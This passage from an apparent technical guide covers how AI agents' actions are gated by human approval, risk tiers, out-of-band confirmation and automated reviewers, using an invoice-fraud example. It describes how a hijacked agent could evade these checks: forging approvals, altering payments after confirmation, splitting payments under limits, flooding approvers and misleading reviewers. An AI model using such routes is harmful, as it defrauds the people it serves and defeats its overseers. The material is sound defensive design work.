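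The old version is short and plausible, but the clerk can't tell from it that the account is new. In the new version, the software takes the payment details from the pending call, the usual account from the supplier record, and the source of the new number from the event log. The assistant must not be able to edit the record or the log, or an attacker could make the two account numbers match. If the assistant changes the account or the amount after the clerk approves the payment, the software requires a new approval.

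The new version still does not tell the clerk who owns the account ending 7730, but the first choice it offers is the telephone call that could settle this. It takes longer to read, and if all forty of the day's payments arrived in this form, the clerk would probably soon skim them. For a payment to an account the company has used for years, the amount, the payee and the words "same account as last time" would be enough.

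## Which actions should need a person's confirmation?

People can carefully answer only a few detailed requests a day, so an organisation has to choose which actions need a person's approval and set rules for the rest. Organisations usually sort actions into risk tiers, where every action in a tier either runs without asking, needs a person's approval, or never runs.

### Sorting actions into tiers

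Four questions settle the tier of most actions:

- Impact: how much damage would the action do if it were wrong?
- Reversibility: can somebody undo it, and how quickly?
- Effect on others: does it reach customers, suppliers or the public?
- Source: could an outsider have written the content that prompted it?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes criteria for automating software work, ranks reversibility first, because a mistake that somebody can undo only has to be repaired. Another of its criteria is whether the action can be checked without relying on the model that proposed it. For example, software can check a payment to a known supplier by comparing the account number with the supplier record.

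*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends applying the rules in a fixed order. The software first blocks anything that matches a "never" rule, then runs anything that matches an "allow" rule, and sends whatever is left, including actions nobody foresaw, to a person. Checking the "never" rules first stops a broad permission, such as "allow payments to this supplier", from overriding a narrower ban.

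For the clerk's assistant, the result might look like this:

| Action | Main reason | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Changes nothing | Run |
| Save a draft reply | Easy to delete | Run |
| Pay 300 euros to an account in the supplier record | Small, and software can check the account | Run, up to a daily total |
| Pay an account that appears only in an email attachment | Hard to undo, and an outsider supplied the number | Ask |
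| Send the customer list outside the company | Nobody can take it back | Never |
| Change the assistant's own approval rules | Would weaken every other rule | Never |

The two payments use the same tool, so the software has to check the arguments of each call as well as the tool's name. Reading can also be risky, because an agent that reads a stranger's email may pick up hidden instructions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action and treats an agent that can only read as safer than one that drafts bank transfers for one-click approval, but its grading leaves out data theft.

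Some designs add a tier between running an action automatically and asking for approval first. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent carries out a medium-risk action, such as saving a draft email, and shows a notice the user can read later. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Either would suit actions that are easy to undo, but not a bank transfer.

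Careful people will disagree about some of these classifications. For *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a reviewer checked draft reversibility classes for 148 tools, agreeing with 75, moving 67 to a higher class and moving six to a lower one. The reviewer approved most of these ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the figures don't measure how often two independent people would disagree. But they show that the ratings depend heavily on definitions. One source of disagreement was who must be able to do the repair. For example, if an administrator can restore a deleted mailbox but the clerk can't, the deletion is reversible only if the administrator's repair counts.

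In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but each company should expect to decide how much risk it accepts, because no list of tiers will suit everyone.

### One action, one plan or one session

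The tier determines when the software stops to ask. Wang and colleagues identify six choices in the design of an approval step, and the trigger is only one of them:

- Object: what the person approves, such as a command, a plan, a set of file changes or wider access.
- Granularity: how much one answer covers.
- Trigger: what makes the software stop. It might be every action, an attempt to leave a restricted area, a high risk score, or the agent's own low confidence.
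- Options: whether the person can only say yes or no, or can also edit the action, comment on it or save the answer as a rule.
- Fatigue mitigation: how the software reduces the number of questions.
- Information: what the request shows.

Granularity makes the biggest difference to the number of requests. Suppose the clerk's assistant has forty payments to make today.

| Rule | Requests | What a "yes" covers | Main weakness |
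|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | 40 | One payee, account and amount | The clerk stops reading |
| Per plan | 1 | A description of the job | The account numbers are still unknown |
| Per session | 1 | Any payment until the session ends | An agent hijacked at noon keeps the morning's permission |

These rules can work together. The clerk could approve the plan once and separately confirm only payments to new accounts. On most days, the clerk would then get one or two requests at most.

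Another common way to reduce requests is a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent's commands can reach only certain files and websites. The software asks for approval only when a command needs something outside the sandbox. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%, which would reduce 200 requests a day to 32. It works well for programming because most of the work can stay inside the project folder. It would prevent few of the clerk's requests, since every payment needs access to something outside the sandbox.

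Session-wide permissions and saved "always allow" answers also lead to what Wang and colleagues call scope creep. Each answer widens what the agent may do, and hardly anything narrows it again. In April 2026, only two of the 21 systems they examined offered a way to take access back step by step. Permissions that expire after a month would be a simple remedy, though people would have to answer a few more questions.

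Wang and colleagues favour approval that adapts to the risk of each action. One research system of this kind, RTBAS, prevented all the targeted attacks in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. None of the 21 products had adopted it.

### What fewer requests are worth

A short calculation shows when tiers reduce the harm an agent does. The expected loss from a day's work is the sum, over all the actions the agent proposes, of

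p × h × r

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, h is the size of the loss, and r is the chance that the action runs if it is harmful. For an action in the "run" tier, r is 1, and for one in the "never" tier it is 0. In the "ask" tier, r is one minus the approver's catch rate, which depends on how many other requests that person has to answer.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day. Ten could each cost 10,000 euros, and the other 190 could each cost ten euros. In each group, one action in 1,000 is harmful. An approver catches 10% of the harmful actions when answering 200 requests a day, and 50% when answering ten. All these numbers are assumptions, although the 10% catch rate is close to what Anthropic's testers managed.

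If the software asks about everything, the expected daily loss is

10 × 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.9 + 190 × 0.001 × 10 × 0.9 = 91.71 euros

If it asks only about the ten costly actions and runs the rest, the loss is

10 × 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.5 + 190 × 0.001 × 10 × 1 = 51.90 euros

Letting 190 actions run unchecked costs an extra 19 cents a day, but the approver's better answers to the other ten save 40 euros. That saving depends on the approver becoming more careful. If the catch rate stayed at 10%, the company would lose 91.90 euros a day, slightly more than before, and would save only the approver's time. Nobody has measured the catch rate of people who answer ten requests a day from a working agent.

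Turan simulated the same tradeoff with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. When reliability began to fall after 25 requests, asking about all 125 actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Asking about 64% of the actions let through 42%, the lowest share for that setting. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so an ordinary office could probably ask about a much smaller share.

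### When an action lands in the wrong tier

Misclassification can reduce or eliminate this saving. The table uses the same assumptions, and the approver's catch rate falls evenly from 50% at ten requests to 10% at 200.

| What goes wrong | Requests per day | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 51.90 euros |
| One of the ten costly actions runs without asking | 9 | 56.90 euros |
| 38 cheap actions go to the approver by mistake | 48 | 59.74 euros |
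| One costly action runs without asking, and an attacker always uses it | 9 | 101.90 euros |

Random mistakes do limited damage here. In the last row, costly harmful actions are no more frequent than before, but they all go through the one route that nobody checks, so the company would have done better to ask for confirmation of every action.

More generally, the saving disappears once the share of harm that ends up in the "run" tier reaches

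1 − (catch rate with many requests ÷ catch rate with few)

This is 80% for an approver whose catch rate is 10% when busy and 50% when not. For a more careful approver, who catches 40% when busy and 50% when not, it is 20%. A company whose staff already check well has less to gain from tiers and can tolerate fewer mistakes in them.

Yan measured how often such mistakes happen when a language model does the sorting. The model read each tool's name, description and list of arguments, and labelled what the tool could do, such as send, spend or delete. On 100 tools it had not seen, its labels exactly matched the human annotators' labels for 69%, and it got the main action right for 90%. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced the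 misses to 11% but raised the share of unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%.

The test included many ambiguous tools on purpose, so errors may be less frequent in ordinary use. But all the descriptions were honest, whereas an attacker who writes a tool can also write its description and keep trying until the tool gets a harmless label. The model also gave inconsistent action labels to five of ten difficult tools when Yan ran it repeatedly. Yan concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

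### When people write their own rules

A company's security team can set tiers for its staff, but someone who uses an agent at home has to rely on the developer's defaults or write their own rules. Yan's main experiment, in August 2026, tested how well people without a software background write such rules. It included the 34 people described earlier, who approved or denied each of 18 actions in a simulated day.

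A second group, of 44 people, had help from an automated reviewer. It let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group, of 35, wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

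| | Approved every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time when writing time was included, but they probably would over weeks of use, because people write them only once.

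Most of the rules left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 of the 245 ran because of an "allow" rule.

It is harder to explain why this group approved so much when asked. The 66.8% is partly due to who was asked, since people who had chosen "never" for a category were not asked about it. But that cannot be the whole reason, because 60% of all this group's overreach actions ran, however the decision was made, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that they had already taken care of safety, but Yan's data cannot confirm this.

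The recruitment is another reason for caution, because Yan assigned people to the three groups at random at first but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. Nineteen of that group's 35 members joined this way and may have differed from the others. The gap was larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 points, so the later recruits do not seem to have caused it. But only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and the true difference could plausibly be from about 10 to 40 points.

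Choosing "ask" was often less cautious than it seems. Both of the actions that touched private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate ones. Of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask" and ten chose "never". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they could not know what would come up that day. Yet when people had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, but set its category to "ask", they approved the action in 24 of 56 cases.

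The study also offers little evidence that fewer requests make people more careful. The group with automated review answered ten requests instead of 18 but did not block more overreach. However, 18 requests in about eleven minutes would hardly exhaust anyone, and no one had real money or data at stake. The effect might be much larger for a developer whose requests fell from 200 to ten.

Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a company cannot judge its approval rules by asking staff whether they like them. Yan recommends showing people in advance which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, and offering narrower rules. For example, after several approved messages to the same person, the software could suggest a rule that allows messages to that person but still asks about new recipients. The user would have to confirm the new rule, because repeated approvals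 may reflect fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warned.

### Many small actions in place of a large one

If an action needs confirmation only above a certain amount, an attacker can keep each action below that amount. If the assistant can pay up to 10,000 euros without asking, an attacker who hijacks it can send 48,000 euros as five payments of 9,600.

The limit should apply to a running total. If the software adds up all payments to the same account, the first payment of 9,600 euros goes through and the second triggers a request for confirmation. The attacker can get around this by spreading the money over five accounts or five days, so the company also needs a total across all new accounts over a longer period. Requiring confirmation for the first payment to any new account, however small, is simpler and would catch all these versions of the attack.

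The total should also be counted across the company's bank account, not separately for each agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that several agents can together carry out an action that none of them could perform alone. For example, five agents that each have a limit of 10,000 euros can together spend 50,000 euros.

Huang and Zhou recommend rate limits and spending caps for actions that are harmless one at a time but harmful together. A spending cap also works when a payment has been misclassified, because it does not depend on recognising bad payments. The company can still lose everything up to the cap, and an assistant making only legitimate payments will sometimes reach it at the end of a busy month.

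OWASP's Playbook 5 recommends limiting the number of requests, which addresses the opposite problem, where an attacker floods the approver with them. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind harmless ones. When the software asked about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it asked about 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100. Well-chosen tiers therefore make flooding harder, but a patient attacker can still succeed, so a limit is a useful second defence. When an agent reaches the limit, the safest response is to pause the agent until somebody has found out why it is making so many requests.

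Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user if its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated blocks usually mean that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems, so asking makes sense. But a hijacked agent would produce the same pattern, and its next attempt would go to a person, who is probably easier to get past than the reviewer. The user should at least see what the reviewer has just blocked.

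### Tiers in current products

The documentation for three products shows how developers separate actions that need a person's confirmation from those that don't. Two of the products are the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes the third, a system whose agents help scientists run large computing jobs.

| Product and mode | Runs without asking | Needs a person's approval |
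|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading files in the project, read-only commands | Most edits, other commands, network access |
| Claude Code, auto | Reading, edits in the working folder, whatever the automated reviewer allows | Anything the user has marked "ask", and the first read outside the working folder |
| Codex, default for projects under version control | Reading, edits and commands in the working folder, without network access | Edits elsewhere, network access, tools marked as destructive |
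| PegasusAI Studio, default | Reading, edits in the user's project folders | Edits elsewhere, submitting a computing job |

All three rely heavily on location, which is easy for software to check. In programming, the folder an action affects is a fair guide to the action's impact and reversibility, especially under version control, where a developer can restore an earlier version. But a folder doesn't show how large a payment is or who will receive an email.

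PegasusAI Studio and Codex also protect the files that control the agent. PegasusAI Studio always asks for confirmation before an agent writes outside the project folders, because a change to the agent's configuration could give it more freedom. Codex makes its own settings folder read-only, even inside a project that the agent may edit.

When deciding whether to ask for approval to use another company's tool, Codex relies partly on what the tool's maker declares. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a call to a tool marked as destructive always needs approval. This protects against a dangerous tool only if its maker is honest enough to include the mark.

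In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer by default blocks the agent from permanently destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete jobs it started itself. Users can lift many of the blocks, but they have to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, a user who wants to let the agent force-push (overwrite a project's shared history) has to name the branch. The permission normally covers one action. When auto mode starts, Claude Code also suspends saved rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule that allows every Python command.

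Anthropic and OpenAI each have a setting for unattended work. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode refuses every action that would otherwise require asking the user, and OpenAI lets users have selected kinds of request refused automatically. This moves those actions from the "ask" tier to the "never" tier, which is safer than letting requests accumulate overnight for someone who will approve fifty at once in the morning.

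Codex can also send approval requests to an automated reviewer, which sorts them by risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can run if the company's policy permits them. High-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always refuses critical ones. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar website, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

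Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users mostly had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted users for every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any of these actions in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a web browser for the user, they could not set any browser permissions.

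## What does confirmation through a separate channel add?

Coding agents usually ask for approval in the same terminal or editor window in which they work. That is safe as long as the agent cannot influence the software that shows the request and records the answer. An agent that can influence that software can show the clerk one payment and make another, or press "Approve" itself, without having to tire or persuade anybody.

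How easily this could happen to the clerk depends on how the company set up the assistant:

- In a chat window, the assistant writes the question and may also decide whether the clerk's reply means yes.
- If the assistant operates the bank's website through the clerk's browser, it can click the bank's "Confirm" button and may be able to change what the page displays.
- If it runs commands on the clerk's computer with the clerk's permissions, it may be able to edit the approval program's settings.

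In the last two cases, the bank cannot tell the assistant from the clerk. OWASP calls an agent in this position a "confused deputy", because an attacker can trick it into using access that the attacker lacks.

Out-of-band confirmation avoids this by asking for the person's consent on a device or channel that the agent can neither read from nor write to. The service that holds the money or data requests the confirmation, and the agent only waits for the result.

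### A payment confirmed on the clerk's phone

Suppose the bank makes no payment for the assistant until the clerk has confirmed it on a registered phone.

1. The assistant submits the payment. The bank stores it without paying.
2. The bank sends the amount, the payee and the full account number to the phone, taking all three from the stored payment.
3. The clerk reads them and confirms with a fingerprint or a PIN.
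4. The phone signs the details with a secret key that never leaves it.
5. The bank checks the signature against the stored payment and then pays.

The signature is

s = Sign(k, account, amount, n)

where k is the phone's secret key and n is a number that the bank uses only once. If the assistant changes the account or the amount after the clerk has confirmed, the signature no longer fits and the bank refuses to pay. Because of n, the assistant cannot reuse the signature for a second payment. It cannot produce a signature of its own either, because it does not have k.

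As with any approval request, the assistant must not write the message shown on the phone. The bank also has to require the signature on every route the assistant could use to pay, or a hijacked assistant will use one that doesn't require it.

The channel must also be one that this agent can't access. The clerk's assistant reads the company's mailbox, so it would receive any confirmation link sent there by email. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids email for out-of-band authentication. It allows both channels to end on the same device if the device doesn't leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. An agent that can read a phone's screen and tap its buttons would violate that condition.

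Confirmation through a separate channel requires a service between the agent and whatever it might damage. A bank or a cloud database can hold an action until a person confirms it. But when a coding agent deletes a file on the developer's own laptop, there is normally no outside service to hold the deletion.

### Dynamic linking in EU payments

Banks in the EU already have to do much of this. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls it dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and create an authentication code specific to both, so that a change to either one invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the details the payer sees against tampering and, if the payer uses a phone, take measures in case the phone is compromised.

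Instead of a signature like the one above, some banks show a code on a device and have the customer type it into the website. If the assistant controls the clerk's browser, it can read the code as the clerk types it, but the code works only for the payment the clerk agreed to.

The protection is weaker when the clerk confirms several payments together. For a batch, the regulation requires the code to match the total amount and the specified payees, but does not mention the amount for each payee. If the attacker's account is one of the 40 in a batch, the attacker could increase the payment to it and reduce the other 39 without changing the total or the payees.

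The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has published a question about hardware tokens that accept only digits and so cannot calculate a code from a full international account number, which contains letters. If a bank used only some of the digits, an attacker might be able to find an account that shares them.

Banks may skip the procedure for certain payments, including those to payees on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. They may also skip it for companies that pay through dedicated corporate systems, if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure. An assistant connected to such a system might therefore never trigger a message to the clerk's phone. A company should ask its bank whether it applies these exemptions before relying on dynamic linking.

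### Backchannel authentication and signed mandates

For actions other than payments, developers can ask for a person's consent on a separate device by using Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which is defined in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021). An application sends a request to an identity provider, the service that manages the user's login. The provider contacts the user's phone, and the user must log in and consent there before the application receives a token, a digital pass that gives it access.

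Auth0, which sells identity software, recommends confirmation through a separate channel in *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026). It advises developers never to let users grant permission in the agent's own chat, and to show them a standard consent screen instead, with a risk summary "that the AI didn't write".

CIBA does not guarantee such a summary. The standard has an optional "binding message", a short text shown on both devices so that the user can see that both are part of the same transaction. The application making the request supplies this text. If that application is the agent's own software, a hijacked agent may be able to write "March invoice, usual account" on the clerk's phone. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity scheme, makes the message mandatory in its version of CIBA and requires it to state a purpose, but the message could still be false.

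The basic standard also has no fields for an amount or a payee, although others may add them. Without them, the clerk might consent to "payments" in general, and the token would then work for any account. A bank can avoid both problems by having its own payment service make the CIBA request, write the message from the stored payment and use the consent for that payment only.

Newer protocols deal specifically with agents that buy things, including the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, explains that AP2 records consent in mandates that nobody can alter without detection. A mandate starts out open, then closes when the checkout is final and covers one specific amount for that checkout.

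If the user is present, the closed mandate does roughly what dynamic linking does. But according to the FIDO Alliance, version 0.2 of AP2 also supports payments when the user is absent, in which case the agent follows instructions the user approved earlier. Like a standing rule, such a mandate can hold a hijacked agent to a spending limit, but the user doesn't see the final purchase before the agent makes it. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes a companion framework from Mastercard, Verifiable Intent, which keeps a tamper-proof log of the actions a user authorised. Such a log helps settle disputes afterwards.

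| Standard | What the person confirms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU dynamic linking | An amount and a payee | In force |
| CIBA | A login and the access an application asks for | Final since September 2021 |
| NIST's out-of-band rules | A login | Final since July 2025 |
| AP2 | A finalised checkout, or instructions given in advance | Version 0.2 published, FIDO standards in development |

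The EU is preparing a new Payment Services Regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), and the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply only 21 months after it enters into force, and the current rules stand until then.

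The FIDO Alliance has two groups working on agent payments. One, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how users delegate actions to agents. The other, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases that agents initiate, starting from AP2.

### Login-prompt flooding

A separate device does not prevent approval fatigue, which attackers were already exploiting on phones before AI agents were common. Many companies protect logins with a prompt on the employee's phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger this prompt repeatedly, hoping the employee will eventually accept one to make them stop.

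*Push authentication best practices, and why number matching alone is not enough* (Bhadauriya, 2026) describes how this happened at Uber in September 2022. An attacker bought a contractor's password on a dark-web marketplace and sent the contractor repeated login prompts late at night. When the contractor refused them, the attacker posed as Uber's IT department on WhatsApp and asked the contractor to approve the next prompt so that IT could fix a bug. The contractor accepted one, and the attacker got in. The attack combined the flooding described in OWASP's T10 with the persuasion described in ASI09.

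The usual remedy is number matching. The login screen shows a number, and the user has to enter it on their phone. In a flooding attack, only the attacker can see the login screen, so the user doesn't know which number to enter. Microsoft has turned number matching on for every push notification from its Authenticator app. Users can no longer approve these from a smartwatch and have to use their phone.

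NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) similarly require the user to transfer a secret from one device to the other, for example by typing it or scanning a code. NIST used to let both devices show a secret and have the user confirm that the two matched, but it dropped this method because people were likely to approve without comparing, as they had done in flooding attacks.

Picking the number from a short list is not enough for NIST, because people can guess. If the phone offers three numbers and the employee taps one at random each time, the chance of hitting the right one within five prompts is

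1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87%

NIST requires the secret to have at least six digits. Five random guesses at a six-digit secret have about a five in a million chance of success. The secret works only once and expires within ten minutes, and NIST advises services to limit how many prompts they send after the last successful login.

It is unclear how much number matching reduces successful attacks. Microsoft calls it a "key security upgrade" but gives no figures, and NIST cites real attacks, but no experiment, to justify its rule. Number matching probably works against flooding, because a reflexive tap no longer lets the attacker in. It works less well against persuasion. Uber's attacker, for example, was already messaging the contractor on WhatsApp and could have sent the number too. NIST therefore does not count any out-of-band method as resistant to phishing.

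### Why a matching number says little about an action

An unexpected login prompt is suspicious because someone who is not logging in should never receive one. The clerk, however, has asked the assistant to pay invoices and expects requests all day. The clerk can copy the number from their own screen in a few seconds. Entering it proves that the clerk is taking part in the session that produced the request, but the clerk can do so without reading the account number on the line above.

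If the clerk instead had to type the last four digits of the account number in the supplier record, the bank could refuse a payment to an account whose number ends in different digits.

A hijacked agent could also flood the clerk's phone with approval prompts. As an optional defence, CIBA lets the identity provider require a code, known only to it and the user, before it sends a prompt. This works well against a stranger who knows only the clerk's user name, but less well against an agent, because the clerk would enter the code in the application and a hijacked agent might read and keep it. The bank or the identity provider can avoid this weakness by limiting the number of prompts.

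### The forged invoice

The attacker's account number can reach the payment in several ways, and phone confirmation deals with some of them much better than others.

| What happens | Result with phone confirmation |
|---|---|
| The assistant presses "Approve" without asking the clerk | The bank does not pay |
| The assistant changes the amount or account after the clerk confirms | The bank does not pay |
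| The assistant shows the usual account on the computer and submits another | The phone shows the real account, and the clerk has to notice |
| The clerk believes that the supplier has changed banks | The clerk confirms, and the bank pays the attacker |

The first two results do not depend on the clerk's attention, so they are more dependable than anything a better-designed request can achieve. In the last case, every part of the system works correctly. The phone shows 48,000 euros and the account ending 7730, which are the amount and account the clerk intends.

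Banks in the euro area already run one independent check on the account. Since October 2025, The Portugal Brief reports, they have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before sending a euro transfer. If the assistant submits the supplier's name with the attacker's account number, the check should find a mismatch. If it submits the account holder's real name, the clerk's phone will show a stranger's name.

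The attacker can try to get round the name check by opening an account under a very similar company name, or by claiming in the invoice that another firm now collects the supplier's payments. The warning should also appear on the clerk's phone, because if the bank returns it only to the assistant that submitted the payment, a hijacked assistant can ignore it or explain it away. Portugal's central bank ran 404 million payments through the check in its first year, so it can work on a large scale, but that figure doesn't show how much fraud it prevents.

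A telephone call is slower but more reliable. The clerk should call a number from the company's existing records, and the assistant should neither look up the number nor make the call. If one payment in a hundred goes to a new account, as assumed earlier, forty payments a day would require about two calls a week. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 20 minutes for a week's 200 payments.

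The call should come before anyone adds the new account to the bank's list of trusted beneficiaries. EU rules require full authentication for a change to that list, but the bank may allow later payments to the account without it. One mistaken confirmation could therefore expose the company to a series of fraudulent payments.

A waiting period would give the clerk time to call and would weaken the pressure of an "urgent" invoice. Under the new EU regulation, when a customer raises a spending limit through an app or by phone, the higher limit takes effect after four hours by default. Customers can shorten or switch off the delay, but that change is also delayed. A company could apply the same rule to new payees.

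The company probably cannot count on a refund if the clerk approves a fraudulent payment. The new regulation would make banks refund consumers who fall for someone posing as their own bank, but it would not cover a company that paid a false supplier. A payment made after other kinds of impersonation generally still counts as authorised, and the signature on the phone would be good evidence that the clerk agreed to it.

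### Approval by two people

Many organisations require a second person to approve large payments. If each approver catches a share c of harmful requests, and their mistakes are independent, the two together catch

1 − (1 − c)²

At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, two people would together catch 25.4%. Two more careful approvers who each catch half would together catch 75%.

The approvers may not judge requests independently, since working in pairs did not help the students in Skitka's study. The table shows how quickly the benefit could disappear if each approver relies on the other. The 13.6% is the testers' result, but the reductions are invented.

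| Approvers | Catch rate of each | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Two, both as careful as before | 13.6% | 25.4% |
| Two, the second half as careful | 13.6% and 6.8% | 19.5% |
| Two, both half as careful | 6.8% | 13.1% |

In the last row, the company pays two approvers but stops slightly fewer harmful requests than it would with one. If each person starts with a catch rate of 50%, the benefit of a second approver disappears once that rate falls to about 29%.

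A second approval adds nothing if two careful people read the same forged notice and both find it convincing. The second approver should instead start from the supplier record, make the telephone call, and decide without seeing the assistant's explanation or the first person's decision.

A second check of every payment would double the 80 minutes a day that the first check takes. Limiting the second check to new accounts removes nearly all of the extra work except the telephone calls. Delays may be a bigger problem than the extra work, because a payment that needs two people stops whenever either is away.

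Some of the benefit does not depend on how carefully anyone reads the request. If a payment needs approval from two registered phones, neither a thief who steals one phone nor a dishonest employee acting alone can make it. An assistant that has built a friendly relationship with the clerk would also have to persuade a colleague who may never have used it. These protections are lost if the second approver leaves a phone and its PIN with the clerk to avoid being interrupted during breaks.

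## Can an automated reviewer replace the human approver?

A company can avoid tiring its approvers by letting a model answer the approval requests, as Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review do. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers refused 13.6%. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and the automated reviewers have done much worse when the harm depended on what the user meant.

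### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic, each action in auto mode goes through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies settles it:

1. The user's own rules come first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule prompts the user, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it run.
2. Reading, and edits in the working folder, run without review, apart from edits to certain protected files.
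3. The automated reviewer, a separate model, judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way.

The reviewer has its own ranking of rules. Neither an exception nor the user's explicit request can lift the highest-ranked blocks, which Anthropic calls hard denies. The built-in hard deny forbids sending code or secrets to outsiders. Users can lift lower-ranked blocks, such as the one on deploying to production.

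The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, instructed to block when in doubt. It clears most actions, and the model reasons only about the ones this check flags. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls from its employees, the second stage reduced wrongly blocked calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the harmful actions.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and instructions hidden in a document don't reach the reviewer directly. Anthropic also found that adding the explanations and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach.

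The drawback is that the reviewer can't determine where a detail came from. A payment reviewer built this way would receive the clerk's instruction to pay the supplier and a payment to the account ending 7730. The story about the new bank would not affect its decision, but nothing in its input would show that the account number came from an email attachment. It could catch the fraud only if the software also gave it the supplier record.

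After repeated blocks, Claude Code asks the user to decide. If it is running unattended, it skips the blocked action and carries on with other work.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, not only in Claude Code. Claude Code still starts in Manual for organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Anthropic's servers can now also review actions as part of the agent's own model request. If they return no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks it.

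### How Auto-review differs

Codex relies first on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes automated review as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no extra permissions. The automated reviewer sees only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, such as a command that needs to run outside the sandbox.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, most edits in the working folder, actions the user's narrow rules allow | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules allow |
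| Reviewer reads tool results | No | Yes, in shortened form |
| Reviewer reads the agent's messages | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
| On by default | Yes | No |

A payment reviewer designed like Codex's would read tool results, so it could notice that the account number came from an attachment. But it would also read the forged notice explaining why, which could mislead it.

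*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those seven cases, so the user had to answer three requests instead of 720.

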